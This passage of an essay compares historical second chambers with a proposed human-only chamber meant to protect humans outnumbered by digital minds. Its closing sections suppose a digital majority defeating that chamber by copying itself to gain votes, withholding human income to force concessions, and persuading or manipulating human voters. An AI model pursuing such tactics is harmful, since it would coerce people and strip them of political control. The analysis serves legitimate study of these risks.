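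Lang won 55 of the 90 seats in 1930 and introduced two bills, one to repeal section 7A and one to abolish the council. This time the governor would not appoint extra councillors to pass them. But opposition councillors let both bills through so that the courts could decide whether section 7A was binding. One of them, Arthur Trethowan, asked for a court order to stop the bills from being presented for assent. The first defendant was the council's president, Sir John Peden, who had written most of section 7A.

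The judges had to decide whether a parliament could make its successors follow a harder procedure. Most British lawyers thought Westminster could not, but the parliament of New South Wales got its powers from a British Act of 1865. That Act said that laws about the parliament's own constitution must be passed in the "manner and form" that existing law required. If section 7A was such a requirement, Lang had to hold a referendum.

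Trethowan won by four judges to one in the state's Supreme Court and by three to two in the High Court. The two High Court dissenters accepted that a law could require a larger majority within parliament, but they did not think it could require the approval of voters, who could not debate a bill's merits or amend it. In 1932 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal in London, sided with the majority and held that neither bill could lawfully be sent for royal assent without voters' approval.

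The case does not prove that a similar lock would protect the House of Lords. New South Wales had a higher law governing how its parliament could legislate, but Westminster has none. That is why Lord Bingham doubted that even an express ban on amending the 1911 Act would be effective.

By the time of the ruling, the governor had dismissed Lang amid a wider political crisis. A conservative government then replaced the appointed council with one of 60 members elected by the two houses, a change that voters narrowly approved in a referendum. Since the governor no longer appointed councillors, packing the house became impossible too.

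Labor tried again to abolish the council in 1961. The council blocked the bill, the government took it to a referendum, and 57.6% voted against it, according to NSW Parliament's *History of the Legislative Council*. The conservative parties had campaigned to keep the council but reform it. In the 1970s the Labor premier Neville Wran set out, in the words of *New South Wales*, "to reform a Council he could not abolish". He negotiated with the opposition, and in 1978 voters overwhelmingly approved a council of 45 members elected directly by proportional representation.

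The two states make a good comparison because they were neighbours with similar voters, parties and institutions. In both, about 60% voted to keep the council, and Labor did better at the next election. Voters evidently liked having a second chamber, but not enough to change how they voted in elections. This mild preference saved the council where abolition required a referendum, but in Queensland the government could ignore it.

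A referendum lock would not help a human-only chamber unless many digital minds wanted to keep it. If digital minds outnumbered humans in the electorate, the majority that controlled the other house could also win the referendum.

### New Zealand's two-clause bill

New Zealand's Legislative Council also consisted of appointed members, and governments learned early that they could pack it with supporters. In 1891 the council obstructed a new Liberal government, which asked the governor to appoint more councillors. He refused until his superiors in London ordered him to cooperate, according to NZHistory's *Legislative Council abolished*. From then on, council seats were mainly a reward for loyal politicians, who served renewable seven-year terms.

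The conservative National Party abolished New Zealand's upper house, the Legislative Council. Its leader, Sidney Holland, first proposed abolition in 1947, while in opposition. MPs defeated his bill, partly because New Zealand did not yet have full power to change its own constitution. Parliament acquired this power later that year, and National won the 1949 election with abolition in its programme.

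In June 1950 New Zealand's Legislative Council had 25 members, 17 of them Labour, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *UPPER HOUSE* (1950). Prime Minister Sidney Holland added a "suicide squad" of members who had each promised to vote for abolition. He appointed 29 of them according to NZHistory, and 25 according to The Spinoff's *The day the suicide squad burned down the house* (2025). The division list supports the higher figure.

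On 15 August the council approved the bill by 27 votes to 20. According to *UPPER HOUSE*, a press report in Papers Past, all the new members who voted were in favour and all the older ones were against, whatever their party. Two new members were absent, so there were 29 new members in all. Unlike the hedgers of 1911, the older members were united in defending their house, but the new members outvoted them.

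New Zealand's Legislative Council ceased to exist on 1 January 1951. The law professor Andrew Geddis told The Spinoff it was remarkable that a two-clause bill could get rid of such a basic part of the constitution. Prime Minister Sidney Holland observed that the remaining house could now extend its own life by ten years and nobody could stop it. In Britain, the Lords can still veto a bill to extend the life of a parliament.

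Grievance against a biased chamber explains Queensland and the Parliament Act of 1911 better than it explains this case. The council had given governments little trouble for decades, and hardly anyone missed it. Governments had packed it so successfully in the 1890s that it lost its independence, which left little to defend. If George V had created hundreds of Liberal peers in 1911, the Lords might have lost its independence in the same way, with each new government adding its own supporters.

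Abolition has also proved hard to undo. Queensland's conservatives won the 1929 election promising to restore the council, but the Depression took priority. In 1934 a Labor government required a referendum before any restoration, copying the rule that conservatives in New South Wales had used to save their own council. In New Zealand, a National government of the early 1990s drafted a bill for an elected senate of 30 members that could delay bills for six months, but Parliament never put the proposal to voters.

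### Chambers that outsiders protect

Canada's Senate is still an appointed house with a veto. *Complementarity* (2018), a paper from the Government Representative Office in the Senate, calls it formally the most powerful unelected legislative body in the western world. Yet senators have rarely used the veto. An analysis cited by the magazine Policy Options found that they had defeated only four government bills since the Second World War, three of them through unexpected tied votes. The fourth would have removed the governor of the central bank.

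The provinces, rather than the senators, make the Senate secure. *Reference re Senate Reform (2014)* (Snyder, 2014) summarises the Supreme Court's advice to the government in April 2014 on how it could lawfully change the house. Elections for senators, or new limits on their terms, need the consent of at least seven provinces with half the population. Abolition needs the consent of every province and both houses of the federal parliament. Senators could delay such a change but probably not stop it, because the constitution lets the Commons proceed without them after 180 days.

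Packing the Canadian Senate is limited too, because a government can add at most eight senators beyond the usual number. Brian Mulroney's government appointed all eight in 1990 to pass an unpopular sales tax. Eight were enough to win a close vote, but not to overcome a large hostile majority, which Asquith had planned to do in the Lords.

Canadian governments have therefore changed the Senate mostly through appointments. Since 2016 an advisory board has recommended candidates from among people who apply, and most new senators have sat as independents. Thomas, in *Moving toward new improved Senate*, finds that senators are more willing than before to propose amendments to government bills. As in the House of Lords after 1999, members grew bolder after a change in how they got their seats, although their powers stayed the same.

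The US Senate went further and became an elected house. State legislatures chose its members until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters without changing the Senate's powers. Proposing the amendment through Congress required a two-thirds vote in each house, including the Senate itself, and three-quarters of the states then had to ratify it. Senators had let earlier versions lapse, but they gave way partly because many states were calling for a convention that could have proposed the change without them. The convention never met, and George V similarly never created the new peers.

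Éamon de Valera's government abolished Ireland's first senate in 1936, when an ordinary law could still amend the constitution. The constitution of 1937 created another senate and required a referendum for any later amendment. When a government asked voters to abolish this senate in October 2013, 51.7% chose to keep it, on a turnout of 39%. It is a weak chamber that can delay most bills for only 90 days. Politicians and university graduates elect most of its members, and the prime minister nominates the rest.

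Canada's Senate contrasts most sharply with the Lords. Senators have no more claim to speak for voters than peers do, but they have kept their veto for over a century. They have used it with restraint, so governments have had little reason to remove it, and the provinces have made removal very difficult.

### Zimbabwe's white seats

Unlike these chambers, the seats reserved for whites in Zimbabwe represented a group of people who feared what a permanent majority might do to them. The country had been the British colony of Rhodesia, where Ian Smith's white government declared independence in 1965 rather than give the black majority political rights. After a long guerrilla war, the parties agreed on a new constitution at Lancaster House in London in 1979. Zimbabwe became independent the following April, with Robert Mugabe as prime minister.

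More than 200,000 white people lived in Zimbabwe in 1980, roughly 3% of the population. Under the constitution, reproduced in Politicsweb's *Zimbabwe's founding constitution*, voters on the white roll elected 20 of the 100 members of the House of Assembly. This roll also included Asian voters and voters of mixed race, whom the constitution called Coloured. Everyone else voted on the common roll for the other 80 members. The 20 members elected by the white roll chose ten of the 40 senators.

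An election report in the archive of the Zimbabwean justice group NTJWG lists 2,883,000 electors on the common roll in 1980, or about 36,000 per seat, and 29,544 on the white roll. If the second figure covers only the six contested white seats, as seems likely, each of those seats had about 4,900 electors, and a vote on the white roll had about seven times the weight of a vote on the common roll.

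The white members could not block ordinary laws, because they held only 20 of the assembly's 100 seats and the Senate could delay most bills for only 90 days. But for seven years, changing the white seats required a unanimous vote in the assembly, so any one member could prevent it. After that, 70 votes were enough, and the white members could no longer block a change by themselves. Two-thirds of the Senate also had to agree, but the assembly could override the Senate after 180 days.

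| | Before April 1987 | After April 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly votes needed to change the white seats | 100 | 70 |
| Votes needed to block a change | 1 | 31 |
| White seats | 20 | 20 |

The government was open about wanting to abolish the seats. On the day the first members took their oaths in May 1980, a minister announced plans to renegotiate the arrangement (The Christian Science Monitor, *Zimbabwe swears in its parliamentarians*, 1980). White voters did little to win over the majority. Smith's party, the Rhodesian Front, had just won all 20 seats, and he stayed in parliament as an opponent of the government. In 1987 the assembly suspended him after he called sanctions against apartheid South Africa "stupid" and urged it to resist them.

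By then more than 80,000 white people had left. The Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites’ Role* says 120,000 remained, less than 2% of the population, and that many of them thought the reserved seats were outdated. Smith disagreed, but even he said of the white members, "We could never influence government", and thought they could only tell ministers what worried white people.

The seven years ended in April 1987, and the government announced its bill in June. Mugabe's party had 67 votes and the main black opposition party, led by Joshua Nkomo, had 13, so together they could reach 70 without any white support.

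In August the assembly passed the bill with no votes against. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status*, four white independents voted for it. Smith's old party accepted that the seats had to go but abstained because it objected to the plan for filling them until the next election. Under this plan, the 80 common-roll members would choose the replacements, which in practice let the ruling party decide who spoke for the white minority. Critics quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe ready to end reserved seats for whites* had predicted that some independents would vote for abolition in return for new seats. Hereditary peers received similar offers in 1999 and 2026.

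The common-roll members elected 15 black and 15 white people to the vacant seats in both houses. The US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1987* says the ruling party had supported all 30. White Zimbabweans therefore still held at least a tenth of the seats in parliament, several times their share of the population, but white voters had not chosen any of these members.

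Other checks on the government weakened soon afterwards. Mugabe's and Nkomo's parties announced a merger on 22 December 1987, and on 31 December Mugabe became an executive president. Only eight members of the assembly were outside the merged party, and seven of them had been elected with the ruling party's support. The white seats could not have prevented the merger, but they would have kept a larger independent opposition in the assembly. Mugabe also campaigned for a formal one-party state but, according to Human Rights Watch, ultimately failed.

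The constitution protected private property for longer than it protected the seats. Until 1990, only a unanimous assembly could weaken the rule that the state must pay promptly and adequately for land it took. Parliament loosened the rule in December 1990, after the unanimity requirement had expired. From 2000 the government seized most white-owned farms, largely without paying for the land. Keeping the 20 seats would not have stopped the 1990 amendment, because blocking it required 31 votes.

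The white seats gave their holders a voice during the transition, when many white people were deciding whether to stay. The seats had no lasting effect on the balance of power. Safeguards with an end date suit a minority that expects to need them less over time, but humans permanently outnumbered by digital minds would need theirs more as the digital population grew.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main cases, with the House of Lords for comparison.

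| Chamber or seats | Basis of membership | Entrenchment | Method of change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | Inheritance, then mostly appointment for life | None | Threat of new peers, then the Parliament Acts and bargaining | Lost its veto and its hereditary members |
| Queensland's council | Appointment for life | None after 1908 | New appointees, then an ordinary Act | Abolished in 1922 |
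| New South Wales's council | Appointment for life, then election by both houses | Referendum from 1929 | Referendums | Survived, with direct election from 1978 |
| New Zealand's council | Appointment, for seven-year terms from the 1890s | None | New appointees, then an ordinary Act | Abolished from 1951 |
| Canada's Senate | Appointment | Consent of seven provinces or, for abolition, all of them | New system of appointments | Kept its veto but rarely uses it |
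| US Senate | Election by state legislatures until 1913 | Two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Constitutional amendment | Kept its powers and gained direct election |
| Ireland's Senate since 1937 | Indirect election and nomination | Referendum | Referendum in 2013 | Survived |
| Zimbabwe's white seats | Election by white, Coloured and Asian voters | Unanimous assembly for seven years, then 70% | Constitutional amendment | Abolished in 1987 |

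Chambers that a government could abolish by ordinary law disappeared, except in Britain, where the House of Lords lost most of its power. Chambers that could be abolished only with outside consent survived. Zimbabwe's reserved seats ended a few months after their protection expired.

Whether members were elected is a poorer guide to survival. Canada's Senate was wholly appointed and kept its seats and powers, while Zimbabwe's white members were elected and lost their seats. But elections may help explain how a secure chamber uses its powers, since American senators reject legislation far more freely than Canadian senators do.

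### Other cases and other causes

Eight cases are too few to measure how much entrenchment matters, and most of these are well-known disputes that ended in a clear result. A fuller list would include Manitoba's Legislative Council, which lasted only from 1871 to 1876 and is the subject of the history *A Tale of Two Houses*. It would also include South Africa, which from 1984 had separate chambers for white, Coloured and Indian people, according to South African History Online, and none for the black majority. Chambers that kept their powers for decades without much conflict attract less attention, so a list of famous disputes probably makes second chambers look more fragile than they are.

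Entrenchment may also reflect a group's existing strength as much as add to it. The American states and Canadian provinces won strong protection for their senates because no federation could have formed unless they joined. They could have defended those senates politically even under weaker rules. A minority that has to ask a majority already in power for protection is in a much worse position.

Even the contrast between Queensland and New South Wales depended partly on individuals. In 1926, three years before section 7A existed, Lang might have abolished his council if all of his party's councillors had voted with him. In 1930 the opposition let his bills pass only because it expected a court case. Without section 7A it would probably have voted them down, and the governor was unwilling to appoint more members to help Lang. Queensland's council might have lasted longer if someone other than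 a Labor politician had replaced the governor in 1920.

Zimbabwe is the only case here of a formerly dominant group with reserved seats, and its circumstances might not hold in another country. The white minority had ruled by excluding the majority, the two sides had fought a war, and the reserved seats gave white voters far more than their share of the assembly. Any of these could explain why the government was so determined to abolish the seats.

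New Zealand's Māori seats suggest that the history and size of such a guarantee affect whether it lasts. Parliament created four of them in 1867, when settlers already outnumbered Māori, and at first Māori had fewer seats than their population justified. A simple majority in parliament could abolish the seats, as it abolished the Legislative Council, but they have lasted for more than 150 years.

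## The case for and against a human-only chamber

Rules that a government cannot change alone can protect an unjust institution as well as a just one, so a human-only chamber needs a moral case as well as strong safeguards. None of the philosophers and political scientists cited below proposes a chamber reserved for humans. Shulman and Bostrom come closest to the subject, suggesting limits on voting power and on the creation of new minds. The case for a chamber has to draw on their worries about the number of new minds and on older arguments about groups that are always outvoted.

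### What humans could lose under equal voting

Suppose AI takes over most human jobs and the state pays everyone a basic income out of taxes. If digital minds are as entitled to the money as humans and their numbers keep growing, an equal payment has to shrink. Shulman and Bostrom expect it to fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller amount needed to keep a digital mind running. Giving the money to whoever gains most from it would be no better for humans, because the amount that keeps one human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

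*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for the consultancy Arb Research, replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call this unfair discrimination. Humans could receive more than digital minds for the same reason. This is a good answer to the claim that justice would force the payment down, but a majority would still have to keep voting for the larger payments.

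The speed of digital minds adds to the danger. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might continue at their historical rate, but on a digital timescale. If digital minds thought a thousand times faster than humans, they would live through a century in about five weeks. A person would then have to survive an implausible number of upheavals to live a normal lifespan, so human security would depend on extremely stable institutions.

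The majority might give up very little by protecting humans. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that are very good at turning resources into welfare, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the third is almost as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think the third could also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because a digital economy would be so rich.

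The Arb Research post criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for never explaining the 90% figure, which presumably assumes that extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty. The exact figure is a guess, but the bargain requires only that humans could live well on a small share of an enormous economy. Shulman and Bostrom consider it harder to stop one side from later overriding the other's interests. A human-only chamber would be one way to try to prevent that.

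### Whether digital minds belong in the electorate

Humans would face a digital majority at the polls only if digital minds could vote. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, test this possibility against the two leading theories of who should have a say in a democracy. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone who has to obey it. Theorists have mostly applied both principles to humans, but Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg ask which properties a being of any species needs to qualify for inclusion.

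Who the all-affected principle includes depends on what counts as an interest. If having a goal is enough, the principle already included both viruses and the AI systems of 2022. A more sensible version counts only the interests of beings with conscious experiences. This would include a conscious AI system, along with children and many animals.

The all-subjected principle can involve up to three tests. The first is whether the law treats a being as a legal person, which lawmakers are free to decide. India and New Zealand have given legal personality to rivers. The second is whether the being can understand and follow the law. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg thought that advanced AI probably could, although a study of self-driving cars had found that conflicting and vague traffic rules in the Netherlands made this difficult. The third is whether the being can judge that the law has a rightful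 claim to obedience. This requires moral concepts of its own, which Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg were unsure AI would ever have.

On one view, a voter needs both conscious interests and the ability to act politically. A machine that could suffer but not understand a law would not qualify, nor would one that could debate justice but felt nothing.

This combined test is reasonable, but a state would struggle to apply it because nobody can reliably detect consciousness in a machine. If officials were too strict, they could exclude millions of beings with a real stake in the law. If they went by behaviour alone, they might let machines with no experiences outvote everyone who has them. A human-only chamber would give some protection against the second mistake, but not the first.

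### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad asked the 67 participants in their February and March 2025 survey how politics might respond to digital minds. For these questions, they had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 and estimate how things would stand ten years after its creation. "Citizens" meant adult biological humans in countries with digital minds.

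| What participants estimated | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citizens who will believe that digital minds exist | 51 | 60% | 62.5% |
| Share who will believe that digital minds should have basic protection from harm | 50 | 50% | 51.7% |
| Share who will believe that they should also have civil rights, such as self-ownership | 50 | 30% | 32.3% |
| Chance that digital mind rights will be one of the five most contentious issues in US politics | 50 | 37.5% | 43.5% |

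Only a tenth of those who answered the question about civil rights expected most citizens to support those rights. Answers to the question about US politics varied widely. About a quarter of participants skipped each of these questions.

Participants in the survey also estimated the chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would "consistently and proactively" claim to deserve civil rights, such as self-ownership, legal personhood and the right to vote. The median was 70% and the mean 57.4%. For claims to legal protection from harm, the median was 80%. Some participants noted that 10,000 could be a tiny fraction of all digital minds, so a few companion apps designed to make such claims might be enough to reach that number.

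Participants' median estimate was that all digital minds together would have as much capacity to benefit or suffer as a billion humans five years after the first digital mind, and as much as a trillion humans after ten years. A few participants expected much slower growth, which raised the mean estimates to about 89 and 498 years, even excluding people who answered "never". These figures measure capacity for welfare, not numbers of voters, so a smaller population could reach the same total if each mind had a greater capacity than a human.

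These estimates do not forecast a digital majority, since the right to vote came up only as an example of a civil right. But they suggest that digital minds could be numerous and demanding rights while most humans still opposed granting those rights. In that case, human voters would set the terms for admitting digital minds to the electorate, and could make a human-only chamber one of them. White Rhodesians were in a similar position when they secured reserved seats before majority rule.

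### Limiting copies instead of reserving seats

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Otherwise a rich candidate could manufacture supporters. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly write that digital beings with moral standing seem to deserve political representation, but that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever beings copied themselves fastest.

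Shulman and Bostrom test possible rules for digital minds by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably restrict it. They might ration permits, or make would-be parents put up enough money in advance to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop elections from depending on who could afford the most clones. For example, people might have to share their voting power with the copies they created.

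Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and 1,000 digital ones, and the digital population doubles every month by copying itself. If every copy could vote, digital minds would outnumber human voters after 14 months, when there would be more than 16 million of them. If copies had to share their original's vote, digital minds would still have 1,000 votes, or about 0.01% of the total.

But each human vote would then count more than 16,000 times as much as a copy's, a far greater inequality than that between Zimbabwe's white and common rolls. Whether such a gap is fair depends on what a copy is. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. One vote for the whole group seems fair if the copies remain nearly identical, but much less fair if they have spent years developing different lives and opinions.

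Vote-sharing also works best for minds that duplicate themselves. The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expected companies to create most of the early digital minds, and a company has no vote to share. A state might instead give each family of copies one vote, but it would then have to decide when two copies had become different enough to vote separately.

Limits on creation avoid this problem, but humans would still eventually lose their majority if digital minds kept qualifying for the vote, even at a modest rate. A human-only chamber would suit this case better. Every digital mind could have a full vote for the other house, and humans would have some protection however large the digital population became. However, no digital mind could vote for or sit in the human-only chamber, even one that had never copied itself.

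### Discrimination by substrate and by origin

Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles to test whether such arrangements are fair. Both concern moral status, meaning how much a being matters for its own sake.

- **Substrate non-discrimination.** If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status whether they run on neurons or computer chips.
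- **Ontogeny non-discrimination.** Two such beings also have the same moral status however they came into existence, so being born gives a mind no higher status than being copied.

The first principle is weaker than its name suggests because, as the Arb Research post notes, it compares only beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who believes that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that computers have any interests.

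Neither principle settles who should vote. Bostrom and Shulman stress that beings with equal moral status may still deserve different treatment. A doctor might give a scarce drug or procedure to a younger patient who would benefit from it for longer, and parents may put their own children first. A state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced minds to remove the incentive to produce them. Bostrom and Shulman offer these ideas very tentatively.

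The two principles therefore allow a human-only chamber, but its supporters need a better reason for it than the fact that humans are biological.

### Seats by biology and seats by birth

A human-only chamber would restrict membership by species, much as the hereditary peerage restricted it by parentage. A digital mind would be ineligible even if it had paid taxes, obeyed the law and advised ministers for decades.

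Supporters of a human-only chamber would probably defend it as the peers defended the Lords, by saying that it protects things a majority might destroy. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2025) quotes Lord Lansdowne's warning that neither the Crown nor the Church nor "our political liberties" would be safe if the Lords lost their veto, but all three outlasted it.

Shulman and Bostrom make a harsher comparison, asking whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They warn that people have used similar positions to justify oppressing many human groups and abusing animals. Their partial answer is that very different minds may be owed different things, but that this does not justify treating a mind that closely resembles a human one as inferior.

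A person who became digital would be the most awkward case. Bostrom and Shulman believe that an accurate enough simulation of someone's brain would be conscious, and that the person could survive as the simulation. If they are right, someone might move to a computer and wake up with the same memories, family and opinions, but no longer be able to vote for the human chamber, and being biological would then seem as arbitrary a qualification as a noble title.

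The chamber could let former humans keep their rights, but it would then have to exclude other digital minds that differed from them only in origin, which is hard to reconcile with the second principle. Former humans could also copy themselves, so the chamber would need rules about copying, the problem it was meant to escape.

Two common defences of human privilege give a human-only chamber little support. One is that people with more power can fairly bargain for a larger share. This argument would also have justified the peers' veto, and it would stop protecting humans once they lost their power. The other is that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that digital administrators, advisers and assistants might have closer ties to the people around them than those people have to strangers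 abroad.

The argument that humans deserve more say simply because they are human therefore fails, and the position humans would be in is a stronger reason for having the chamber.

### The argument from persistent minorities

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh offers a way to make that case in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021). He argues that strict majority rule can conflict with political equality, one of the values it is supposed to serve. Although all votes count equally, members of a lasting majority have more power than members of a persistent minority because they can expect enough other people to vote as they do on issue after issue. Abizadeh calls this advantage the power of numbers. He concludes that democratic equality sometimes requires formally unequal institutions, such as a federal system that gives extra weight to smaller regions.

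A human among a billion like-minded digital voters would have an equal vote but almost no prospect of winning. Digital minds could also vote together more reliably than any human majority, because exact copies would start with identical goals.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, doubt that Abizadeh has identified what is wrong. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who vote repeatedly on whether to keep white supremacy, with every white voter always in favour and every black voter always against. Ingham and Kolodny agree that each black voter has a serious objection to this. But no individual voter, white or black, has any chance of casting the deciding vote.

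Abizadeh gives some credit to every vote on the winning side, even one that was not needed. Ingham and Kolodny reply that a black voter who voted yes would also be on the winning side and would earn almost the same credit. The white voter has more power only if one assumes that most other white voters would have voted no if he had, and Ingham and Kolodny reject this assumption. Similarly, a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it will usually see rain, but he has no power over the weather.

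They also describe a group of five in which one voter usually loses by four to one but sometimes wins by three to two, when her vote is decisive. If she wins more than three in 23 votes, she has more individual power than any one of the people who usually outvote her.

Ingham and Kolodny are persuasive about individual power, but the minority still has other complaints: its members never get what they want, the majority's laws may oppress them, and as a group they never decide anything. Each complaint may need a different remedy. A bill of rights enforced by courts might be enough to prevent oppression, but reserved seats with real powers are a better remedy for a group that never decides anything.

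Outnumbered humans would not necessarily be a persistent minority. Shulman and Bostrom think that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If the digital vote split, humans might hold the balance of power, as the Irish Nationalists did in 1910. The argument for a human-only chamber is therefore strongest if most digital voters are copies of a few originals, which is also when limits on copying would help most.

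### Where the comparison with the peers breaks down

The peers represented only themselves, whereas every human could be eligible to vote for a human-only chamber and to stand for it. Voters could remove members who served them badly. Humans would still be a minority in the other house, so the chamber need not give them control of the government. Reserving seats by biology would still exclude digital minds for something they could not change, but it would represent a whole population rather than give a small class extra representation.

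The peers were also heavily outnumbered, but they were wealthy. Levitsky and Ziblatt note that limits on majorities have often protected powerful minorities, including slaveholders in the American South. Humans would have a stronger claim to protection if they were vulnerable as well as few. They might be vulnerable, because competition from digital workers could push wages below what a human needs to live.

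But humans might instead own most of the land and computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a case could be made for leaving existing humans with a substantial share of all accessible wealth, perhaps 10%. If humans were a tiny fraction of the population, that share would make each of them extraordinarily rich on average. A chamber that used its veto to protect their fortunes from tax would look much like the House of Lords in 1909.

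The chamber's powers matter as much as its membership. Levitsky and Ziblatt defend limiting elected majorities to protect basic liberties or the democratic process, but not to stop them from passing ordinary laws. By this test, a human-only chamber could justifiably block a law that took away humans' right to vote, their freedom of speech or their control over their own bodies, but not ordinary laws.

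Taxes and benefits are the difficult case because they are ordinary legislation but also where Shulman and Bostrom think humans would be most exposed. A veto limited to measures that would leave humans without enough to live on would be much easier to defend than a veto over every budget.

Helmke and Paine (2022) argue that limits on majority rule can persuade a minority to accept democracy instead of fighting it. If the protected group could not use force anyway, the limits risk doing democracy more harm than good, because the group can use old rules against the majority. By this reasoning, a human-only chamber would be most useful while humans could still shut down or fight digital minds. But this argument is about keeping the peace and leaves open what a minority deserves. Humans who could no longer defend themselves would need more protection, even though they would have less to bargain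 with.

The digital majority might accept the chamber willingly. Shulman and Bostrom note that societies already accept protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also consider designing new digital minds to support human privileges, but recognise that it may be wrong to shape someone's preferences to secure their consent. Consent obtained this way would be weak evidence that the chamber was fair, much as the promised votes of New Zealand's suicide squad were weak evidence against its upper house.

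## Which steps a digital majority could repeat against a human-only chamber

British governments threatened to add members to the Lords, passed laws without the peers' consent, used that procedure to shorten how long the peers could delay bills, relied on the peers' restraint, and removed members while exempting some of them. A digital majority could copy some of these steps more easily than others. The claims below about what digital minds could do come from the works cited, but those works do not compare a human-only chamber with the Lords, so the conclusions about the chamber are inferences from the British record.

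Assume that humans elect the chamber, that it starts with a veto, and that digital minds control the other house.

### Adding members

Asquith's threat to create new peers would have failed against a chamber with a fixed number of seats that only voters could fill. A digital majority could not quickly enlarge the human electorate either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a copied mind is mature from the start, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and must then grow up before voting.

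If the government appointed the members, packing the chamber would be as easy as it was in Queensland and New Zealand. The government would need a few hundred humans willing to vote as the majority wanted, and a population of millions would surely include them.

The weak point of an elected chamber is the definition of a human. Many humans might support a law that counted people who moved their minds to computers as human, since they would not want to lose their vote by making the move. But if copies also counted, one former human who doubled in number every month would have more than a million votes after 20 months, and whoever could pay for the most computers would control the chamber.

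Allowing one vote per person would not settle the matter. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that this rule assumes people are separate and easy to count, and that there is probably no clear answer to how many persons are in a system that can copy itself and merge with its copies. Limiting the vote to people with living biological bodies would close the loophole but exclude every former human. The chamber would also need a veto over changes to this definition of a voter.

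A digital house could also leave every seat to humans but choose the members itself, as Zimbabwe's parliament did with the white seats in 1987. That would require a change in the law, which the chamber could block.

The majority might also win over the existing human voters. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and suggest that people may need special interfaces or guardian AIs when dealing with such systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the opposite possibility, that people become so suspicious of AI arguments that they ignore even good ones. Such voters would be harder to manipulate, but they might elect members who refused every reasonable bill.

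### Passing laws without the chamber

The Parliament Act of 1911 needed the peers' consent, and a similar law would need the human-only chamber's consent if that chamber had a veto over changes to its own powers. If the majority could not threaten to add members, it would need another threat to obtain that consent.

The most obvious step to repeat is withholding money. If most humans lived on a state income, the other house could refuse to pay it until the chamber gave up its veto. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a state that hands out wealth generated by AI no longer depends on its citizens' taxes and gains economic leverage over them.

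The chamber could reply by rejecting the whole budget, as the peers did in 1909. But humans need food every day, so they might have to give in first. A constitution could weaken the threat by continuing the previous year's payments whenever the two houses failed to agree on a budget.

### A year's delay for minds that think faster

Suppose the chamber had already given up its veto for a power to delay bills by a year. By the earlier formula, a majority that was sure its bill would survive and had a yearly discount factor of 0.9 should concede at most 10 out of 100 to avoid the wait.

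Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. Even at a hundred times human speed, a digital mind would live through 100 subjective years while the chamber delayed a bill for one calendar year. If the mind discounted the bill's value by 10% for each subjective year, the delay would leave the bill with about 0.003% of its value (0.9^100).

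| How the majority discounts | Value left after one calendar year | Most it should concede, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per calendar year | 90% | 10 |
| 1% per subjective year | about 37% | about 63 |
| 10% per subjective year | about 0.003% | almost 100 |

A majority that discounted each subjective year by 10% would find a calendar year's delay almost as bad as a veto, so the chamber could demand nearly any concession that left the bill worth passing. If the majority discounted by calendar time instead, its speed of thought would make no difference, and the chamber would have no more leverage than the Lords have against a patient government.

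Which case is more realistic depends on the minds and the bill. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life brings. By the same reasoning, digital minds waiting a year for a new right would go without it for a subjective century. But minds can suffer from a long wait without caring much less about the future. If they expected to live for many thousands of subjective years, they might discount each one by only 0.1%, and the bill would keep about 90% of its value after the century's wait.

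How much of a bill's benefit is lost to delay depends on its subject. A power station takes months or years to build however fast its planners think, so a bill on power stations might lose 10% of its benefit if delayed by a year. A bill on the working conditions of digital minds could lose far more in the same time.

A delayed bill could also become more likely to die. Earlier, this chance seemed close to zero for a permanent majority that agreed on a bill, but the majority could change its mind over 100 subjective years. If support had a 1% chance of collapsing in each subjective year, the bill would have about a 63% chance of dying before the delay ended. Even a majority that discounted by calendar time should then concede up to 67 out of 100. Exact copies with fixed goals would be less likely to change their minds.

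The chamber's own members would still think at human speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where humans are awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. On the same scale, a hundredfold acceleration would leave them ten minutes.

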